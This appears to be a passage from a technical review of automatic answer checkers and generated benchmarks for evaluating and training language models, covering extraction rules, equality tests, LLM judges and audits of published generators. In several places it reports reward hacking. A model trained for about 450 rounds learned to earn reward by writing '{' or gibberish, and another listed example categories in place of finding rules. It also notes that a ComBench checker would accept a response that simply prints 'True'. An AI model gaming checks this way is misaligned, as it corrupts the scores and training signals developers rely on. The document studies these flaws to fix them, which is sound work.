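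When only part of a task is formalized, the score doesn't measure whatever the checks leave out. A summary can quote an article accurately and still mislead by omitting its main point. Formalizing more of the task can also move the disputed judgment to an earlier stage, such as translating the text into formal rules. ArgGYM can check a translation from English into formal rules because its generator wrote the English from known rules. A real court decision doesn't come with such rules, and two lawyers could formalize it differently.

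An LLM judge with written criteria can cover more of what matters, but its verdict is only approximate. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, selecting responses with such a judge raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular response is correct. A more modest approach, used in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization*, is to have a language model look for specific errors and to trust its rejections more than its approvals, because finding one error is easier than certifying that there are none. Developers still have to measure how often the rejections are right, since the model may flag something that isn't a mistake.

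## Reading and grading the model's response

Suppose a generated problem is to find the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag with 3 red and 3 blue ones. The correct answer is one half, which a model may write as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or \frac{1}{2}, the last being LaTeX, a typesetting language that models often use for mathematics. The response checker has to find the answer in the response, convert it to a value, compare the value with the label and award credit. The mathematics evaluator in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, follows the same steps and also reports what it read from the response and the label, which helps people trace grading errors.

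The apples checker would reject all four forms. It takes the last whole number in the response, so it reads them as 2, 5, 50 and 2. This checker accepts all four:

```
def final_answer(response):             # find the answer
    found = re.findall(r"Final answer:\s*(.+)", response)
    return found[-1] if found else None

def to_value(text):                     # normalize and parse
    text = text.replace(" ", "").rstrip(".")
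    text = re.sub(r"\\d?frac\{(\d+)\}\{(\d+)\}", r"\1/\2", text)
    if text.endswith("%"):
        return Fraction(text[:-1]) / 100
    return Fraction(text)

def check(response, label):             # compare and award credit
    text = final_answer(response)
    try:
        return text is not None and to_value(text) == label
    except (ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
        return False
```

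The table shows how simpler comparisons treat the same four answers once the checker has found them.

| Comparison | 1/2 | 0.5 | 50% | \frac{1}{2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last whole number | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Same text as "1/2" | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Python decimal number | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Python fraction | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
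| Code above | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

### Finding the answer

A response usually includes reasoning, which can contain many numbers. A checker that takes the first number can give credit to a response that mentions the right value but gives a different final answer. One that takes the last number would read "1/2, since 3 of the 6 marbles are red" as 6.

The usual remedy is to ask for a marker, such as "Final answer:" or the LaTeX command \boxed{}. A correct response without the marker then fails. This is arguably a failure to follow instructions if the question clearly asked for the marker, but it is a false negative if the requirement exists only in the code. The code above also rejects "Final answer: 1/2, because half are red", since it tries to read the whole line as a fraction.

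Some checkers look for the answer in several places. The checker in Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, takes the last boxed answer. If there is none, it looks for a phrase such as "answer is", and then falls back on the last non-empty line. Each extra rule finds more correct answers but may also pick up text that the model didn't intend as its answer. If a response has several marked answers, the checker needs a rule for choosing among them, because accepting any match would reward a model for listing every plausible value.

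The choice of answer-extraction rule can affect scores more than the difference between two models does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of contest problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

### Normalizing and parsing

Normalization removes differences in form that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as spaces and a final period, but it can also change the answer. The code above deletes all spaces, so it turns the mixed number "1 1/2" into "11/2". The checker then wrongly rejects the response if the label is 3/2 and wrongly accepts it if the label is 11/2.

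Percent signs cause a similar problem. If the question asks what percentage of the marbles are red, the label may be 50, and the code would reject "50%" because it converts that answer to 1/2. A checker that drops percent signs and ignores factors of 100 would accept "50%", but it would also accept the wrong answer "0.5%".

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checker configurations on 4,990 answers rewritten in ways that don't change their meaning. Every rewrite is correct by construction, so any rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge individual cases. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin scored each one only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the percentages cover somewhat different sets of answers.

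In the audit, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false negatives from the default LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face. For example, it accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected the same answer with a period at the end. This configuration accepted all 20 test answers with a percent sign, but the library accepted none of them when set to read plain expressions. Real models don't produce all these forms equally often, so the audit doesn't show how many points a model would lose.

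A checker can also fail to reach a verdict because it can't parse an answer or runs out of time. One of the four configurations gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted the rest. Most benchmarks have to count a missing verdict as a wrong answer, as the code above does when parsing fails. But if a developer counts crashes as rejections when testing the checker on wrong answers, a checker that crashes on everything appears to have no false positives. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, separately from accuracy.

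The verdict can depend on which packages are installed. In a PyTorch library for reinforcement learning, the reward code for MATH tests mathematical equality if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise only compares the text. Without the package, an answer of 0.5 wouldn't match a label of \frac{1}{2}.

### Testing equality

Two fractions are easy to compare exactly, but if the answer is a formula, the checker may have to decide whether two different expressions are always equal. The standard method is to subtract one from the other and try to simplify the result to zero.

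No program can tell, for every pair of formulas, whether they are equal. In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class contains the expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function, absolute value and substitution of one expression into another. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can decide equality for all of them either.

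A checker for this whole class must therefore sometimes give up, run forever or make a mistake. Calculating both expressions to many digits can prove that they differ but not that they are equal. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 but not equal to it. A generator's author can avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers come from a simpler class, such as fractions or polynomials, for which exact tests exist.

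Polynomials also have a fast random test, which is to substitute random numbers for the variables and see whether the two sides agree. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of a false positive. Let the difference between the two polynomials have total degree d, the largest sum of exponents in any term. If the difference isn't identically zero, and the program draws each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, then

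P(the difference equals 0) ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is how many numbers S contains.

Suppose the label is (x + y)³ and a model answers x³ + y³. The difference is 3x²y + 3xy², which has degree 3. If the program draws x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999, the wrong answer passes with probability at most 0.3%. The actual probability is about 0.2%, because the two sides agree only when x or y is 0. With three independent draws, the bound falls to 0.003³, or less than 3 in 100 million. The test never rejects a correct polynomial if the arithmetic is exact.

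The set S has to be large. If it contained only 0 and 1, the test could never distinguish x² from x, and the bound of 2/2 would guarantee nothing. The lemma also applies only to polynomials. For example, √(x²) equals x for every positive number, so a program that draws only positive values would accept x as equivalent to √(x²), although the two differ whenever x is negative.

### Tolerances, order and duplicates

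For decimal answers, a checker usually accepts small differences. One of the configurations in Xin's audit accepts a response r for a label y if

|r − y| ≤ 0.0001 × |y|.

If the label is 10,000, the allowance is 1, so 10,001 passes. Among the answers it could parse, this configuration rejected every off-by-one error when the label was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the label was 10,000 or more. The accepted errors are false positives if the question asks for a count. A fixed tolerance is instead too loose for small labels. With an allowance of 0.001, a response of 0 matches a label of 0.0005.

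Whoever writes a generator knows what type of answer each template produces and can choose the grading rule to match. Counts must match exactly. If the question asks for three decimal places, a correctly rounded answer can differ from the exact value by at most 0.0005.

Another option is to ask for an answer with only one natural form. The AIME problems that Cheng and colleagues use as seeds often describe a probability as m/n in lowest terms and ask for m + n, so the four ways of writing one half all give 3. But 1/4 and 2/3 both give 5, so a model that finds the wrong probability can still get credit.

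Answers with several parts need rules about order. If an equation has the solutions 1 and 3, "3, 1" is as good as "1, 3". But the order of (2, 5) matters if it is a point or an interval, and doesn't if it is a pair of solutions. One of the checkers in Xin's study of model answers ignores order in all of these cases, so it would accept (5, 2) for the point (2, 5).

The checker also has to count duplicates. The prime factors of 164 are 2, 2 and 41. If the checker compares the factors as sets, which keep only one copy of each value, it will accept "2 × 41", which is 82. Sorting the model's list and the correct list before comparing them ignores order but keeps duplicates.

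### Witnesses and partial credit

Testing the model's solution directly, instead of requiring an exact match with a stored answer, avoids rejecting correct solutions that differ from the stored one, but the test has to cover every condition of the problem. A Sudoku checker that tests the rows, columns and boxes but not the numbers given in the puzzle would accept any correctly completed Sudoku grid, including one the model had memorized.

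A subtler gap appears when the witness is a general rule. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model must find a rule that explains which examples belong to a category. The checker applies the rule to the examples and compares the results. Some models learned to list each example's category instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker also tested each rule on an equivalent task with different names, where such a list is useless.

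Most benchmarks give full credit or none. Partial credit gives more information about near misses, but it also rewards guessing and copying. In an eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of identifying everyone correctly, but it gets half of the people right on average. If a Sudoku is scored by the share of correct cells, a model that copies a puzzle with 30 of its 81 cells filled in scores 37%.

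In training, developers sometimes give separate rewards for format and correctness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such system, used in an attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A response gets 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. It then gets 2 points if the answer fully matches the label, −1.5 if it partially mismatches and −2 if the program can't read the answer or finds none. If a parsing bug makes a correct answer in the right format unreadable, the response therefore totals −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for a readable answer that doesn't match.

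### Testing checkers with constructed responses

Fuzzing finds bugs by giving a program many unusual inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to checkers for three kinds of response: answers to arithmetic questions, short Python functions, and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). For each kind, Ray wrote a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one, and gave both the same responses. Ray generated the responses from templates and so knew in advance which were correct. Some responses, for example, gave the right number and then contradicted it, and others left out the final-answer marker.

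Ray repeated the test with ten random samples. Each arithmetic sample contained 200 responses, 120 of them wrong. The loose checker, which takes the first number anywhere in the response, accepted an average of about 100 of the 120 wrong responses, a false-positive rate of 0.832. Ray then added checks one at a time.

| Arithmetic checker | Wrong responses accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| First number anywhere | 100 |
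| Also requires a final-answer marker | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also uses a tight numerical tolerance | 0 |

The contradiction check removed nothing at that stage, but the order of the checks affects how much each appears to contribute. For Python functions, the loose checker accepted any program that printed the expected text, even if the function didn't return the right value. Removing that rule cut false positives from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding tests that the programs hadn't been written to pass removed the rest. For tool calls, the largest improvement came from checking the values in the request, such as a meeting date, as well as the field names.

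Ray also ran existing software on 100 arithmetic responses, 60 of them wrong by the study's strict rules. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All 10 were in the "partial answer" category, where the expected value appears in a sentence without the required marker. Accepting them may be reasonable if a benchmark doesn't require a marker.

A second checker, based on the algebra program SymPy, accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the 60 wrong ones. It could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. Ray presents this as a trade-off between strictness and coverage, though the narrower coverage didn't lead the SymPy checker to reject any correct responses in this sample. It could still do so on real responses in formats that the sample didn't include.

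These rates depend on which responses Ray constructed and which bugs went into the loose checkers. They show which mistakes a checker can make, not how often real models trigger them. But training could make such mistakes more common. Ray ran a simple search that kept whichever response templates the loose arithmetic checker rewarded. By the end, that checker accepted 97% of the responses, while the strict one accepted 15%.

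### How often checkers reject correct answers

On real responses, rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each checker rejected. The first four collections contain mathematics problems, and the last covers a wider range of subjects, including physics and finance.

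| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

At least 98% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But they also rejected some correct answers, such as 45° where the label was π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the label used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. Huang and colleagues report that the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but this figure fits only the VERL checker, which mainly compares text. The other two average 7–8%.

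False negatives were more common for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match with rules. A rule-based checker can therefore understate the gap between strong and weak models.

Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, with no false positives. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. A manual check of 200 of the responses judged correct found only one mistake. The abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of model-generated responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, a checker that rejects just 7% of its correct answers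 would produce a figure this high.

The count also depends on what qualifies as correct. Xu and colleagues' examples of false negatives include an answer of 85.71 when the label was 600/7, and an answer of 1.3% when the label was 1.27%. Neither answer exactly equals its label, so the grade should depend on whether the question asked for an exact value or a particular number of digits.

Xin's study instead compared checkers with human labels on 5,556 answers from a small model. Exact text comparison agreed with the labels 75.9% of the time, comparison after normalization 89.5%, and a numerical checker 98.2%, but the numerical checker could parse only 30.9% of the answers. Xin deliberately included many answers on which the checkers disagreed, so these figures don't apply to ordinary responses. The best checker also depended on the form of the answer. For example, the numerical checker did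 best on fractions, and text normalization did best on intervals and coordinates.

False negatives have affected published rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (February 2025) reports that the company re-scored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because the earlier mathematics grading was broken.

Most of these measurements involve existing collections whose labels take many forms. Generated items should have fewer false negatives if the author limits the form of the answer and states it in the question, although published generators have also had checker bugs.

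### Using a model as a fallback

Some developers grade responses with rules first, then use a language model to recheck only the rejected ones and recover any correct answers. Xu and colleagues trained a small model for this role, which added 6% to their training time.

The drawback is that the rules reject nearly all the wrong answers, so those also go to the language model for checking. Each one it accepts is a false positive that the rules alone would have avoided. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model checking answers on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Suppose this model is the fallback for the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers, and the two make mistakes independently. If the tested model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the rules alone would give it a score of about 717. The fallback would recover about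 70 correct answers but also accept about 67 wrong ones, raising the score to about 854.

In tests by Huang and colleagues on Skywork-OR1, a fallback model trained specifically to check answers made fewer errors than a general model of the same size. Math-Verify alone rejected 12.3% of correct answers, and 1.2% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Adding a general model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced the share of correct answers rejected to 8.0%, but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong to 5.0%. With the specially trained model instead, the combination rejected 2.4% of correct answers, and 2.0% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

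Accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't show how reliable a fallback will be during training. Huang and colleagues made another small checking model more accurate by training it further. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning against this checker, the model being trained had learned to earn rewards by writing a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. A different checking model, which gives its verdict without writing its reasoning first, showed no sign of this problem in the same kind of training.

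## Using language models to write the generators

Each seed problem needs its own generator, and a benchmark may have hundreds of seeds. In *VeRA*, a language model writes the generators. Cheng and colleagues give this model, which they call the teacher, a seed problem with its known answer and ask for a template, a sampler and an answer program. They describe the labels as human-free and independent of any model's opinion because a program computes each one. But a model wrote that program, so the labels' accuracy depends on how well the pipeline checks it.

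### From a seed problem to a generator

The teacher can write two kinds of generator. An equivalent generator keeps the seed's solution method and changes the numbers, names, wording or language. A hardened generator changes the problem itself, for example by adding a condition, so it needs a new answer program.

Both kinds go through the same basic tests. The response must contain every required part, the code must run without errors, and the sampler must produce valid values often enough to be useful. The code runs in a sandbox with no network access and can import only the Python modules for mathematics, random numbers and fractions. It can't call an algebra program or a solver, so the method only works for problems with a formula or a search short enough to write out in full. If a candidate fails, the pipeline sends the error back to the teacher and requests another, up to 20 times.

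The teacher produced an acceptable equivalent generator on the first try for all 1,319 GSM8K problems, 29 of the 30 AIME-2024 problems and 27 of the 30 AIME-2025 problems. The remaining four AIME problems needed more attempts. On Beyond-AIME, a harder set of 100 problems, it succeeded on the first try for 63 and within 20 tries for 89. For the other 11, the pipeline reused the seed with a new opening phrase, such as "Rephrased challenge:". A model that has memorized the seed's answer can give it again on these items, but they still count toward the 100 "equivalent" ones.

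Harder seeds also cost more. Cheng and colleagues spent about $3,000 on 270 AIME problems, or $11 each, compared with less than 8 cents for each GSM8K problem. They drew no more than two items from each generator in their experiments, so each item accounts for at least half the cost of writing its generator.

### The triangle problem

The AIME triangle problem described earlier illustrates both kinds of generator. Triangle ABC has a circumscribed circle with center O and radius R, and an inscribed circle with center I and radius r. The line IA is perpendicular to OI, and the task is to find AB × AC.

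The solution takes three steps:

1. Euler's formula gives the distance between the centers, OI² = R(R − 2r).
2. Triangle AIO has a right angle at I and its longest side is OA = R, so IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr.
3. In any triangle, AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr, which here equals 6Rr.

For the seed's values, R = 13 and r = 6, this gives 468. The sampler must require R > 2r rather than R ≥ 2r. If R = 2r, the triangle is equilateral and O and I are the same point, so there is no line OI for IA to be perpendicular to.

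The hardened version replaces the right angle with an angle θ. If θ is the angle AIO, the law of cosines gives

R² = IA² + OI² − 2 × IA × OI × cos θ.

The program solves this for IA and adds 4Rr to IA² as before. With R = 15, r = 5 and θ = 60°, OI² is 75 and IA² is 300, so the answer is 300 + 300 = 600.

This version needs more careful wording than the original. Two lines that cross at 60° also cross at 120°, so "the angle between IA and OI is 60°" could mean that angle AIO is 120°. IA² would then be 75 and the answer 375. A triangle exists for each reading. The original problem was unambiguous because two lines that cross at 90° form four equal angles. Cheng and colleagues' pipeline diagram shows a Spanish version that gives values for R, r and θ without saying which angle θ is. The diagram may abbreviate the question, but a template with the same omission would have two defensible answers,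 with only one labelled correct.

### One known answer

For equivalent generators, the pipeline also runs the answer program on the seed's own values and rejects it unless it returns the known answer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that any later change in a model's score can't come from labeling errors.

That claim is too strong, because a wrong program can still give the right answer for the seed, as in the apples example. For the triangle problem, a program that returned R × r² would pass, since 13 × 6² is also 468. Such a coincidence is unlikely if the teacher derives the formula independently, but the teacher is given the answer in advance and gets an error message when its program fails to match it. It could adjust the program until it fits, or even hard-code the seed's answer.

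The test also depends on the seed's label being right. *KisMATH* found wrong labels in GSM8K at a rate that implies about 15 in the full test set. A correct program would fail the test on a seed with a wrong label. Since every GSM8K seed passed on the first try, the teacher probably wrote some programs that reproduce a wrong answer, unless the team had corrected the labels beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that the new GSM8K items are cleaner overall. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original 1,319 problems (2.1%), but only 10 of 1,319 new ones (0.8%). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of fewer ambiguous or mislabeled questions. Newly written templates could well be clearer than the originals, but slightly easier numbers would also reduce the number of missed problems.

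### A model as the judge of hardened items

A hardened problem has no known answer to compare with, so the pipeline uses a second model, the judge, to check whether a proposed answer to the finished question is correct. The judge does this five times in random order, twice with the program's answer and three times with a wrong answer close to it. If the program's answer is a whole number, the wrong ones differ from it by 1 to 9. The item passes if the judge gives the expected verdict at least four times.

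Mixing right and wrong answers catches a judge that approves or rejects everything, since such a judge would score only two or three out of five. A judge that guessed at random would still pass 6/32, or 19%, of items.

The wrong answers differ from those that real mistakes would produce. For the hardened triangle, they would lie between 591 and 609, so they would never include 375. If the judge interpreted the angle as the teacher did, it would accept 600, reject the other numbers and pass the item even though it was still ambiguous. According to its instructions, the judge also receives the teacher's reasoning, which may contain mistakes. It can therefore identify the wrong answers by comparing them with the teacher's result, without solving the problem.

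Doctoral students in technical subjects checked 50 randomly chosen AIME variants to measure the judge's reliability. The four-out-of-five rule had accepted one incorrect variant and rejected three correct ones. Requiring five out of five would have rejected the incorrect variant, but also 14 correct ones, or 28% of the sample (the paper gives 22%).

Because the sample is small, one false acceptance in 50 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 11%. On the 500 hardened items made from Beyond-AIME, a 2% error rate would mean 10 wrong labels, and an 11% rate 55. The rate among accepted items must also be somewhat higher than 1 in 50, since the sample included items that the judge had rejected. The team also chose the four-out-of-five rule using the same 50 variants, which tends to make the rule look better than it is.

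The judge decides which items enter the benchmark, though it never changes their labels. On Beyond-AIME, it rejected 44% of the candidates that the answer program had accepted. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 rejections by hand and found that some were correct items too hard for the judge. This limits how hard the benchmark can become, because even when the program computes an answer that no model could find, the item is kept only if a model can recognize that answer as correct.

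Labeling the hardened items doesn't require a person for each one, but it depends on two models. The equivalent items have a firmer basis because they are tied to an answer from a person, though only one.

### What the scores show

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each five attempts per item. The table shows average scores in percent. For hardened items, the last column gives the score on a smaller set containing only the item from each seed that a model had picked as the hardest. AMO-Bench contains olympiad-style problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

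| Benchmark | Kind of new item | Seeds | New items | Seed score | New score | Hardest per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Equivalent | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.9 | 95.2 | – |
| AIME-2024 | Equivalent | 30 | 60 | 84.5 | 70.2 | – |
| AIME-2025 | Equivalent | 30 | 60 | 79.2 | 72.1 | – |
| Beyond-AIME | Equivalent | 100 | 100 | 58.3 | 57.3 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | Equivalent | 198 | 871 | 79.3 | 79.4 | – |
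| AIME-2024, second paper | Hardened | 14 | 70 | 84.9 | 67.8 | 58.6 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hardened | 100 | 500 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| AMO-Bench | Hardened | 50 | 244 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 38.4 |

The GPQA-Diamond items don't test the method, because no program computed their labels. A strong model answered each rewritten question several times, and the team kept only the questions for which most answers matched the expected one. This filter helps explain why the average barely moved.

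### Why the AIME scores fell

Every model did worse on the new AIME items for both years, and the average score fell twice as far for 2024 (14.2 points) as for 2025 (7.1). Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization. The 2024 problems had circulated for a year longer, and the same pipeline rewrote both sets. GPT-5.1-high's scores fit this explanation well, falling 16.7 points for 2024 and 0.3 for 2025.

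The sets are small, however. Each seed contributes two of the 60 new items, or 3.3 points. If two of the 2024 generators had wrong labels, or made questions that were too hard for every model, that alone would lower the average by 5 or 6 points, which is most of the difference between the years. Fourteen of the 16 models fell further on 2024, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because they all answered the same 60 items.

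Memorization also explains the scores on the new items less well than it explains the falls. It would inflate a model's score on the 2024 seeds, but it wouldn't make the new 2024 items harder than the new 2025 ones. Yet GPT-5.1-high scored 88.3% on the new 2025 items and 75.3% on the new 2024 items, and GPT-5-high scored 85.3% and 74.7%. The 2024 contest may have been harder for these models, with memorization hiding the difference on the seeds. Faulty or unusually hard new 2024 items would produce the same scores.

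In one seed problem from *VeRA*, each corner of a regular octagon is randomly colored red or blue, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. Gemini 3 Pro solved this but failed the version with a 12-sided polygon. The label for that version is correct, since 1,094 of the 4,096 colorings qualify. Cheng and colleagues present the failure as a sign of memorization, but the new problem also takes much more work. In the octagon, a suitable rotation always exists with up to three blue corners and never with more than four, so only the case of four needs careful counting. The 12-sided polygon needs careful counting for four, five and six blue corners.

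The other example is better evidence for memorization. The seed asks how many ways black and white chips can be placed on a 5 × 5 grid so that all chips in the same row or column share a color and no more chips can be added without breaking that rule. The new version has only two cells, side by side. Both must be filled with the same color, so there are two placements. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 902 for the seed but answered 5 for the two-cell version. Greater difficulty can't explain that mistake, but this is a single example that the team chose as an illustration.

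Memorization, greater difficulty and wrong labels could all have contributed to the drop in scores, and the averages don't show how much each contributed. Hand-solving the new items that most models missed would at least show how many of those items have wrong labels.

### Outliers and "hardened" items that were easier

On GSM8K, the average score hardly changed, but Cheng and colleagues report that the new items separate the models better. The standard deviation of the 16 scores rose from 0.6 to 2.3 points. Nearly all the increase comes from one model, Kimi-K2-thinking, which fell from 95.0% to 86.6%. Without it, the standard deviation on the new items is about 0.8.

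That model's other scores suggest a technical problem. It scored 15.1% on the 70 hardened AIME-2024 items but 45.7% on the set of supposedly hardest ones. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2001, it scored higher on the hardened versions (71.4%) than on the seeds (59.6%), while every other model scored lower. Leaving this model out reduces the average fall on the hardened AIME-2024 items from 17.1 to 13.5 points.

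On AMO-Bench, 15 of the 16 models scored higher on the "hardened" items than on the seeds, even though the teacher is told to write problems good enough for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checks also favor easier problems when the seeds are this hard, because the teacher must be able to write a program that solves the new problem and the judge must be able to recognize the answer. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as feedback about which changes make problems harder, and acknowledge that the judge's ability limits the method. The difficulty of a "hardened" generator therefore has to be measured against that of its seed.

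### Rules that run backwards

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a different check, which needs neither a known answer nor a judge. Each task shows a few inputs with their outputs, and the model being tested has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. A language model writes each rule as a Python function f, along with a second function g that should undo it. The pipeline then tests whether g(f(x)) = x for each input. This check caught bugs, such as a case where g failed to undo f's rotation of a string.

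Ma and colleagues state a theorem that passing this check guarantees a unique solution, but they prove only that no two inputs share an output, because g could not return both inputs from the same output. The proof also assumes that the check holds for every possible input, although the code tests only some.

A person solving the task needs a different kind of uniqueness, where the examples allow only one answer. Suppose the examples are 5 → 6 and 7 → 8, and the person must say what 10 becomes. The answer is 11 if the rule is to add 1, but 9 if the rule is to swap each odd number with the even number after it. Both rules are reversible and would pass the check. Ma and colleagues recognize that several rules can fit the same examples and prefer the simplest, but their check doesn't test whether the intended rule is the simplest one.

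The check also excludes any rule that loses information. Sorting a list, counting its members and subtracting one number from another can each give the same output for different inputs, so no function can undo them. Most of the answer programs described so far would fail the check.

GPT-5-mini filtered out trivial tasks, generated new inputs and graded the final answers. It was also one of the 14 models tested. People picked 20 rules from ARC, a well-known set of grid puzzles, as inspiration. The benchmark's 1,054 items cost $16.86 in total, but the benchmark is built from only 72 rules.

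On 108 of the tasks, people scored 68.5% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 39.8%. Ma and colleagues conclude that models have fundamental deficiencies in abstract reasoning, but some of the gap may have other causes. They report a "collapse rate" on the full benchmark of 39.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 100% for Qwen3-8B, which answered nothing correctly. Such failures can come from the format of a response or a breakdown partway through, as well as from a misunderstood rule. People's 31.5% error rate is also consistent with some tasks having more than one reasonable answer.

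### When models write the response checker

Numerical answers need only a simple checker, but many tasks have a large number of correct solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 such tasks, which involved calling software tools, changing records in a simulated business or app, or repairing code. They then tested the checkers on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions that the models had not seen.

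The models' checkers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

Most of these mistakes came from checkers that rejected every solution. In four further runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers did this, and they accounted for more than 93% of the valid solutions rejected. On the remaining tasks, its checkers accepted over 90% of valid solutions. A checker that rejects everything also gets a perfect score on invalid solutions, which inflates the figures for rejecting them.

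In one task about a customer's credit card, valid solutions could include looking up the customer's past disputes. The checker's list of permitted operations omitted this lookup, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Another checker identified office products by keyword, but its keywords didn't cover headphones. Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty checkers to see why the models' own tests had missed such errors. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that fit its mistaken assumption. In the other eight, no correct solution had ever passed the checker, but the model submitted it anyway. They chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split is not evidence of how common each cause is.

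Checkers in existing benchmarks were not always reliable either. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original materials had confirmed faults. In 35 of those 45, the code counted skipped tests as passed.

These results are more relevant to generators whose answers are plans, code or other witnesses than to *VeRA*, where the model writes a program that computes the answer and grading is a simple numerical comparison. They don't give an error rate for *VeRA*.

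### Adding human review

A simple safeguard is to require that a checker accept at least one solution known to be correct. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 50 fixed olympiad problems, rather than to generators. Each problem asks for a construction, such as a coloring or a network. A language model drafts the exact instructions and puts a known solution into the required format. After people have reviewed these, a model writes the response checker in Python. A model then compares the instructions, formatted solution and checker with the original problem, the checker must accept the known solution, and a person inspects everything a final time.

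Testing a checker on the known solution would expose one that rejects everything, but not one that accepts only that solution. The final inspection therefore includes questions about that second fault, missing conditions, and invalid constructions that look plausible.

The review still missed flaws in the record that Zhang and colleagues print as a full example. In the original contest question, two companies run cable cars between n² mountain stations. It asks for the smallest number of cars per company that guarantees that some pair of stations is linked by both. The answer is n² − n + 1. The added construction task sets n = 33 and asks for the largest network in which no pair is linked by both. It appears in the same prompt and states that each company must have exactly 1,056 cars, which is 33² − 33. A model can infer the answer to the first question from this number, though it still has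 to prove it.

A more serious flaw is that the checker reads the construction by running the model's response as Python code. The checker is meant to test every condition in the problem, including the number of cars and whether any pair of stations is linked twice, and print "True" if the construction passes. A response that printed "True" and then quit would be accepted before any of these tests ran.

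## Errors found in published generators

In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues published an audit of Reasoning Gym and SynLogic in their paper on Reasoning Core. They confirmed serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators and in nine of SynLogic's. (*SynLogic* (2025) describes 35 logic tasks, each with its own response checker.)

### How the audit worked

The team searched for faults in two ways. First, GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 reviewed the source code, sample questions, labels and response checkers. Second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered sample questions without reasoning first. These questions came from the easiest settings, where errors are easier to identify. If a response did not get full credit, Claude Opus, a stronger model, examined the case and then a person reviewed it. The team reproduced every confirmed fault by hand rather than accepting a model's opinion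 as proof.

Only the code review could find a checker that gives every answer full credit, because having a model answer the questions would flag nothing. The team also counted only faults that affect the default settings, so the totals are best read as minimums. They don't measure how often labels are wrong, since one faulty generator may mislabel nearly all its items and another only a few.

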